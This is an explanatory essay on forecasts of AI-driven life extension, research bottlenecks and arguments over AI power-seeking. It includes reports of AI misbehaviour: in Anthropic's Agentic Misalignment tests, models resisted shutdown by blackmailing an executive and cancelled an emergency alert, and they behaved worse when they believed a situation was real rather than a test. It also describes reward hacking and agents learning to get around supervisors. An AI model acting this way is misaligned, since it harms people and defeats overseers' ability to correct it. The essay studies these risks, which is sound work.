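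She also has to survive until the gains are big enough. If the risk of death follows the earlier example (1% at 60, rising by 10% a year), about 7% of 50-year-olds and 55% of 75-year-olds will die within 11 years without medical progress. Small differences in age could therefore lead to very large differences in lifespan. De Grey calculated in 2004 that if the risk of death at every age fell by 10% a year forever, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. The older person would get the treatments too late to avoid many years of frailty, when the risk of dying is high.

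Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google, expects AI to speed up gains in life expectancy. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he estimates that people who take good care of their health now gain up to four months of life expectancy for each year that passes, and he expects this to reach a full year by the mid-2030s. He argues that medicine is becoming an information technology. Instead of finding drugs largely by trial and error, researchers would use AI to simulate the body and test billions of molecules on a computer, and their progress would speed up as computing has. His example is the cost of reading a person's genome, which fell from about $50 million in 2003 to as little as $399 in early 2023. Later, he expects tiny robots to maintain the body's cells. People would still die from accidents, violence and some infections, as Gefen (2026) explains in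 *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*.

But cheaper genomes have not yet produced similar growth in lifespan. By Kurzweil's own figures, life expectancy rose by little more than one month per year from 1980 to 2000. He claims a present gain of four months per year for unusually careful people, and even their gain would have to triple to twelve months within about a decade.

De Grey's version of the argument relies more on repairing damage to the body than on computing. If the first therapies removed about half of each kind of damage, a 60-year-old with 25 years left would, by his estimate, become biologically 15 to 20 years younger. The therapies would keep removing some of the new damage, so the patient would then age at about half the normal speed and would not be biologically 60 again until about 90. With no further progress, the patient would die at around 125 instead of 85.

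Researchers would meanwhile have had 30 years to improve the therapies. A drug that only slowed ageing would help this patient much less, because it would leave the existing damage in place. In a 2024 interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans*, de Grey suggested that medicines postponing ageing by about 20 years would be enough to start the process.

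The second round of treatment would have to repair damage that the first could not, which may well be harder. De Grey accepts this, but he thinks better therapies would more than make up for it. He points to the history of other technologies. The first powered flight was a difficult breakthrough whose date nobody could have predicted, but the improvements that followed came in small, fairly regular steps.

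De Grey has also used aviation to make the opposite point. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he asked what had happened to flying cars and why nobody had gone to Mars. He answered that people "can't be bothered" (de Grey, 2007, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*). He was explaining his doubts about predictions for AI, but medicine also needs money and public support. He would presumably reply that people care more about staying alive than about supersonic travel.

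Slow feedback could delay the later treatments even if funding continued. According to Fight Aging!, a website that supports life extension, it will take at least 10 to 20 years to learn how any combination of rejuvenation therapies affects human lifespan. That would take up a third or more of the 30 years, unless researchers had a quicker way to measure ageing.

A single kind of damage left unrepaired could also be enough to kill people. De Grey left most mutations in the DNA of the body's cells off his list of damage to repair because he thought that, apart from those that cause cancer, they would be harmless until people were several times as old as anyone is now. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) models a world in which such mutations are the only remaining cause of ageing and puts the median lifespan at 146 to 194 years. That is roughly double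 today's and consistent with Amodei's 150, but far short of 1,000. The model assumes that nobody transplants organs or slows the rate of mutation, so much longer lives would require one or the other in the model.

### Steele's version relies less on AI

Andrew Steele, a British science writer, argues in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (2026) that many people may already be young enough to benefit. He cites Amodei's forecast as a reason for hope, but his main point is that there is plenty of time. The average person in the world is about 30 and has more than 40 years left. They don't need a cure for everything in that time, because each breakthrough only has to arrive before the disease that would otherwise kill them.

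This has happened before on a smaller scale. Steele imagines a child born in the 1950s whom the new polio vaccine saves from an early death. In the 2000s that person has high cholesterol and takes statins, which scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The statins may prevent a heart attack, and the person lives long enough to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

Steele thinks some treatments now in trials could be the next steps. One gene-editing treatment switches off a gene in the liver and sharply lowers cholesterol. In a trial of insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells, 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed injections. A vaccine tailored to each patient's tumour has had impressive results against melanoma.

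But all of these treat particular diseases and don't stop people ageing. Steele estimates that life expectancy is currently rising by a couple of months per year, about a sixth of the rate escape velocity requires. If that continues, he expects life expectancy to be only a few years higher by the time people now in their thirties and forties approach it. The claim in his title therefore depends on treatments for ageing itself.

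Steele does not expect those to appear without a deliberate effort. Chace reports in *Andrew Steele* that he thinks people should measure the distance to escape velocity in research money instead of years. Companies and funders are spending plenty on drugs that clear worn-out cells, but they neglect most of the other processes behind ageing. Steele estimated that dealing with all of them might cost about $100 billion, or $100 for each person in the developed world.

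## How quickly can greater intelligence change the physical world?

Both scenarios require AI to change the physical world quickly. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years is less extreme, but it also depends on laboratories as well as computers. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could make an enormous difference to factories and medicine if a shortage of good thinking holds them back, but it would spend most of its time waiting if the constraint is something else.

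### Can an AI learn about the world by thinking?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, invented the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and he expects "not much" to happen the next day. Some enthusiasts, by contrast, expected such an AI to work out how proteins fold within hours, order custom proteins from online laboratories and have advanced nanotechnology within days.

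Ageing is one of Kelly's main examples. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking about it, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly accepts that a very intelligent AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly, but denies that it would bring instant discoveries.

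Protein folding partly supports Kelly's argument and partly counts against it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences about as accurately as laboratory measurements, after biologists had worked on the problem for some fifty years. It got far more out of existing data than Kelly's essay would lead readers to expect, but it had to learn from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out one by one over decades. Its success also did not lead to nanotechnology within days.

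Pinker (2026) makes a more general claim in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

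Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the models will at some point pass human intelligence. He says his argument requires nothing more complicated. He also cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which mental abilities are correlated, so that some animals are more capable in general. Similarly, the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills. Alexander accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just before AI reaches the human level.

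Alexander also faults Pinker's earlier predictions. GPT-3 struggled with questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, though GPT-4 could answer that one. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures, and in 2023 still doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

This is good evidence that AI can keep getting better at a wide range of mental tasks, but it is less relevant to Pinker's point about observation. A question about trophies contains everything needed to answer it, but no amount of arithmetic can show whether a new drug damages the liver after ten years of use without relevant data.

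People disagree about how much data a better mind would need. Yudkowsky wrote in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if he is right, the superintelligence would still have to test the hypothesis. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and astronomers then had to wait for a suitable eclipse, in 1919, to check its prediction about how much the Sun bends starlight.

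### How much one slow step matters

A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a team spends 70 days of a 100-day research project on reading, planning and analysis, and the other 30 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 7 + 30 = 37 days, which is 2.7 times as fast as before. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 30 days, which is only 3.3 times as fast.

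If a fraction *s* of the work can't be sped up, the whole can't go more than 1/*s* times as fast, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The tenfold speed-up in Amodei's compressed century is therefore possible only if *s* is at most 10%.

Amodei takes this problem seriously. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he asks how much difference extra intelligence makes to a task, and he lists five things that can limit it:

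- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a certain rate, and so do the experiments that use them.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not do much better until it had a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only a little further ahead than people can.
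- People impose constraints, through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have kept nuclear power and supersonic flight from having the effects they could have had.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasise the human constraints. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, though methods may improve within months.

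Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be especially slow where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

Slow adoption would be a major obstacle to life extension, because a treatment can't help patients until doctors prescribe it. It would be less of an obstacle to an AI that has seized factories and can run them itself, since it wouldn't have to persuade managers to reorganise. But the AI would first have to get control of the factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have good commercial reasons not to hand over important operations to systems they can't control.

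The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI would quickly become superintelligent in the first place. According to the "singularity hypothesis", an AI that could improve itself would set off a rapid series of improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad replies that research tends to get harder because people make the easy discoveries first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace took roughly 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. He adds that self-improvement can also have bottlenecks. For example, an AI might rewrite its code in seconds but then wait months for the chips it needed to run the new version.

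### Ways round a bottleneck

One reply is that the 30 days of waiting in the example aren't fixed. If AI designed experiments that let the team learn twice as much from each one, the team would need only half as many. The waiting would fall to 15 days, and the greatest possible speed-up would rise from 3.3 to 6.7 times. The AI might also run several experiments at once, although this wouldn't help if each one depended on the result of the last. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare earlier results with possible explanations on a scale no individual could match, and use them to improve the next experiment.

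Amodei expects the slow steps to limit AI heavily at first. He thinks AI would find more ways around them over time, such as laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. Of his five limits, he treats only physical laws as absolute.

During the Second World War, the United States converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks. *AI 2027* cites this as a precedent and predicts that a superintelligence would direct such a conversion better than people did. The war shows that industry can change much faster than it normally does. But the conversion had the support of the government, the companies and most of their workers, and it still took years.

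The speedup from greater intelligence depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas function, a formula in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. In the example, if the number of experiments stayed the same, this formula would make the overall speed equal to the speed of thinking raised to the power of 0.7.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of the whole if nothing replaces experiments | Speed of the whole if thinking partly replaces them |
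|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 times | 126 times |

The two assumptions give nearly the same result when thinking doubles in speed, but very different results when it becomes a thousand times as fast. The dispute is hard to settle with evidence from today's AI because both sides would predict a modest speed-up.

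### AI research at Anthropic

The effects of AI on research should show up early at AI companies, which use their own models heavily and don't have to wait for slow biological experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on the company's models, computing power and staffing.

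Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

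METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

AI may have to make researchers' work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better software and more computing power. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

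Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these two inputs matter equally and can partly replace each other. If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, doubling the pace of software progress takes 2² = 4 times as much work from the researchers, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. She raises the second figure to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees informally report.

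If Cotra is right, a very large gain in the speed of researchers' work has produced a much smaller gain in progress, even in a field where most experiments run on computers. She allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which is also one of Thorstad's main points. But in her model, further gains in the researchers' speed would keep raising the overall rate of progress, so the model doesn't imply that progress is close to a limit. If nothing could replace the slow steps, a tenfold gain in one part and a twofold gain overall would mean that about 44% of the work couldn't be accelerated, and that the whole could never go more than 2.25 times as fast as it used to.

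Programming is a simple case of the same uncertainty. In an online discussion of a model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader considers people who spend half their time on work other than coding. If nothing can substitute for that other work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about his assumptions.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against the kind of early slowdown that Thorstad's argument might suggest. Outsiders can't check the finding, though, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic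 redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

The assessment also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The link between benchmark scores and broader abilities is uncertain. The assessment's main implication for the two scenarios is that very capable AI may arrive sooner, but it didn't measure how fast such an AI could build a factory or test a drug.

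### Mathematical proofs and untested hypotheses

AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, part of the thinking was done before the 88 hours began, but AI still completed in days a proof mathematicians had sought for decades.

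A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, without experiments or construction, so AI can try a huge number of ideas and discard the bad ones at almost no cost. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose that one idea in 10,000 is right. If a computer can check each idea for a tenth of a cent, checking all 10,000 costs $10. If each check is an animal experiment that costs $10,000, checking them all costs $100 million. An AI with better judgement could reduce this cost. If one in 100 of its ideas were right, testing 100 would cost $1 million. But it might need the results of many earlier experiments to develop that judgement.

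Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for signs of such limits in scientists' work. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

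But about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's work, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

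This is roughly what Kelly's argument predicts, although the survey doesn't measure how much faster science as a whole is moving. The answers are scientists' own impressions, and frequent users of AI may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited people through online panels. A longer list of hypotheses may even help. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will discover more if it can choose the best ten out of 1,000 instead of out of 20, provided someone can tell which are best. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this choice as a central problem once AI makes scientific reasoning abundant. It gives the example of Google's Co-Scientist, a system whose agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Human experts still decided which of those hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

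Robots could relieve the shortage of laboratory time, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that they can so far do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Mihai Codreanu, interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, also allows that AI may improve, describing discovery as limited by tasks that it "may not yet be very good at".

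AI has also begun to contribute to biology. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 Claude agents. Some critics object to presenting AI as the discoverer. They argue that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

AI's success in mathematics and software makes it hard to argue that AI can't do original intellectual work, or can do it only slowly. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of work in which each attempt uses up materials and time. Most laboratories and factories do some of both. Engineers can test a machine part's design on a computer in minutes, but if they need a new building to make it in, the concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength. The present state of laboratories doesn't prove sceptics of rapid physical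 change right either, since nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence with many robots could do.

### Does the power to destroy imply the power to heal?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that nearly every account of how AI could wipe out humanity assumes an extraordinarily capable AI, and that such an AI could benefit people just as profoundly. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett replies that people could just as easily use technology that powerful to cure ageing.

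His argument is a challenge for anyone who doubts only one of the scenarios. Someone who says slow experiments will stop AI from curing ageing has to explain why they wouldn't also slow an AI developing a new biological weapon. And someone who expects a superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle to killing humanity should expect one with better goals to overcome many of the obstacles to treating ageing.

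Barnett does not think intelligence would be enough by itself. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. For similar reasons, he doubts that better medical AI alone could reverse ageing. He puts more hope in general-purpose AI agents that could work throughout the economy, and he accepts that what makes such agents useful also makes them risky.

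Even if an AI had great power both to kill everyone and to extend lives, the two outcomes could differ in likelihood and difficulty. People would resist an attempt to kill them by hiding, fighting back, looking for medical defences and trying to shut the AI down. An AI working on ageing would have the help of doctors, investors and millions of willing patients, so it could openly ask for laboratories, tissue samples and money. It could also try again after many failures, while a failed attack might alert people who had not known they were in danger. A treatment that worked for only some people would still lengthen their lives, but an attack would not cause extinction if it left survivors.

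Other differences make killing easier. A treatment for ageing has to leave the rest of the body working, perhaps for decades, and side effects may take years to appear, which is partly why clinical trials exist. A weapon doesn't have to be safe, and an attacker can find out much sooner whether it works. There are also far more ways to kill a person than to reverse ageing. An attacker might not need a new discovery, since people have already built weapons that can kill millions.

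Delay also affects the two scenarios differently. An AI that wanted to kill everyone might wait if slow experiments and construction delayed its plans by thirty years, although people would have that much longer to discover its intentions. A treatment for ageing delayed by thirty years would come too late for most people now over 60.

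## Would a highly capable AI act against human survival?

An AI able to kill everyone would still need a reason to do it. One possible reason, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, is that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal might seek them even if that harmed people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts part of this thesis but argues that nobody has shown that an AI would go far enough to threaten humanity.

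### How much power would an AI seek?

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom ran together. "Goal Realization" is the claim that things like money and power would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things. Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful, but he denies that this will lead agents to pursue it regardless of the harm to others. He gives himself as an example: he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

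Goal Pursuit also leaves open how much power the agents would seek. The extinction argument needs the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but few people rob banks and very few want total control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

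This comparison is reassuring only if AI systems have something like human scruples. Even one system that wanted control might also be enough to create the danger. Suppose companies independently built 100 very capable systems, each with a 1% chance of seeking control over humanity. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, though the others might help stop it.

A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will probably build some misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals the developers didn't intend, and that these systems will have no reason to hold back. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to care very little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that getting enough of it would outweigh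 the harm. For example, if an AI counted disempowering humanity as a loss of a million points and each new paperclip as a gain of one, it would take over to get two million paperclips but not to get 900,000.

Researchers who expect severe misalignment often point to failures in training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. In a real experiment, developers rewarded a simulated agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

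Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue to some degree. But many of the examples involve very simple systems, and none comes close to the degree of misalignment needed to cause a catastrophe. He gave Russell's cancer goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, because its aim would be to save lives and avoid unnecessary harm.

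The answer is good evidence that a modern model wouldn't misunderstand its instructions as crudely as Russell's superintelligence does. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do with a difficult task to finish, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and then act differently.

However, an AI may not need human values to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely, as long as it did so in the situations that matter. For example, a company might accept an AI with a strange attitude to tomatoes if it reliably shut down when ordered to.

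### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Some researchers have tried to make the argument more rigorous with mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues published the best-known results in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Their model describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. The rewards represent its goal.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or go to place A or place B. It can stay in either place or move between them. Each minute the robot spends shut down, at A or at B is worth 1, 2 or 3 points, with a different value for each state. There are six ways to assign the points.

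| Shutdown | Place A | Place B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go to A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go to B |

Shutting down is best in only two of the six cases. If the robot had 99 places to go instead of two, and all 100 states were worth different amounts, shutting down would be best in 1% of cases.

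Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the agent's present state and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in it. *V*\* is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onward if it always chose perfectly, and E is an average over the goals it might have. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front stops power from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. In the example, the shutdown state has a power of 2, its average reward per minute. Place A has a power of about 2.7, because from there the robot can choose the better of two places.

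The theorems extend this to more complicated environments. If one state offers all the possible futures that another does, after relabelling the states, the first state has at least as much power under "most" rearrangements of the rewards, meaning at least as many as favour the other state. Another theorem shows that moving towards the larger set of futures also tends to be the best choice, if the agent can't reach either set in some other way. Both results hold for any value of *γ* below 1. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

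Thorstad objects to the conclusions people draw from the theorems. Power in this technical sense is the ability to get what one wants. An agent could seek it to save whales or help people, and the theorems don't show that it would need to disempower humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. An AI that resists shutdown would be harder to stop if it tried to take over, but its resistance doesn't show that it would try.

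Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one describes the agent's choices. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland had 98 states and the outside world had two, the same counting method would imply that the agent prefers Dreamland in 98% of cases. Either developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that 98 ways of counting sheep are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which undermines the counting method that made shutdown look unlikely.

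Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of what it would do if those goals were rearranged. For example, he would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, because there are many crimes he could commit against her and only one way of helping. But it wasn't luck that he didn't become one, because his upbringing and ability to learn made some values much more likely than others. He expects training to do the same for a capable AI.

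The theorems do support the narrower conclusion that if developers chose an AI's goals blindly, few of those goals would favour shutdown. The disagreement is then about how far training differs from a blind choice. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit its training rewards, and proved under some simplifying assumptions that it would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But many goals may fit the same rewards, and Thorstad and Yudkowsky would disagree about whether training tends to produce the benign ones.

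A gap in the mathematics doesn't mean the danger is small. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, lead author on the original theorems, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. He said that it "depends on what we do next", a judgement about developers' choices that the theorems couldn't show.

### Does an AI have to want anything?

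The theorems assume that an agent has a goal, and some critics doubt that AI systems have any. Gowers relied on this objection in January 2025, in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was recorded but never released. In October 2026, he described his old arguments as "layer-1", meaning that they occur to people when they first think about an issue and already have well-known replies.

The reply is to define an AI's wants by its behaviour and leave its feelings aside. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes Gowers's definition: "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". People use the word this way when they say a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. On this definition, Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%".

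He then multiplies this by the chance that an AI with wants will want to kill everyone and the chance that it will be able to. Answering the "no wants" objection therefore settles only one of the three factors. If that factor is 1 and the other two have made-up values of 2% and 50%, the probability of extinction is 1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%.

Pinker's best-known objection to AI doomsday scenarios, set out in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that they confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and doesn't provide the end. Humans often want to dominate one another because they evolved by natural selection, in which their ancestors competed for food and mates. Engineers design AI for other purposes, so in his view it has no reason to start wanting power as it becomes more intelligent. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary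 Stories About AI?* (2026) takes a similar view of stories in which AI acquires a will to survive, suggesting that they reveal more about people than about language models.

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from it that a clever AI need not be hostile, but Bostrom infers that such an AI need not be kind either, and could come into conflict with people without any urge to dominate them. The chess robot in Omohundro's example resists shutdown because it can't win games while it is off. Pinker's argument counts against stories in which an AI becomes a tyrant simply by becoming intelligent, but it doesn't address conflicts like the robot's.

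Some researchers think selection could also give AI the drives that Pinker associates with evolved creatures. If AI systems copied themselves with small variations, those best at spreading and avoiding deletion would become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes his dispute with three biologists and AI scholars who have warned about such "evolvable AI", and answers the title's question with "nothing much". He and the philosopher Simon Friederich have compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people do the selecting and can favour obedience. The comparison is fair for AI companies today but would no longer hold for systems that spread without permission.

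In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that people impose them, while living things have purposes of their own. He thinks AI could move towards having its own and sees tiny hints of this already. The distinction may matter a great deal for the moral status of AI, but it offers less protection against accidents. People can give an AI a purpose, as the tomato agent's developers did, and it can pursue that purpose in ways they never wanted.

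### Why training for long tasks produces persistence

MIRI considers it very likely that a superintelligence would show goal-oriented behaviour. Training AI agents to work for hours or days without help may produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent must get past 20 obstacles to finish a long task and earn its reward. An agent with a 90% chance at each obstacle will finish about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). One with a 99% chance, perhaps because it keeps trying different methods, will finish about 82% of the time. Training that rewards finished tasks will strongly favour the second agent.

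Persistence makes such an agent useful, but a security rule or a human supervisor can also be an obstacle. Unless developers train the agent to respect these, it may learn to get around them as it would any other obstacle.

This shows that AI systems can have goals in a sense that matters, but not that those goals will be unlimited. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines "utility maximization", in which an agent always does whatever best promotes a particular set of preferences. For many preferences, such an agent has reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially all the resources in the universe. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they would still compete if there wasn't enough energy for both projects. An agent that works persistently on a task and stops when it's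 finished has much less reason to take over the world.

### How AI agents behaved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, the model read company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

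These results come closest to lethal conduct, but Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and nobody was in danger. The models may also have treated some of the scenarios as fiction. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI might behave well only while it believes it is being tested.

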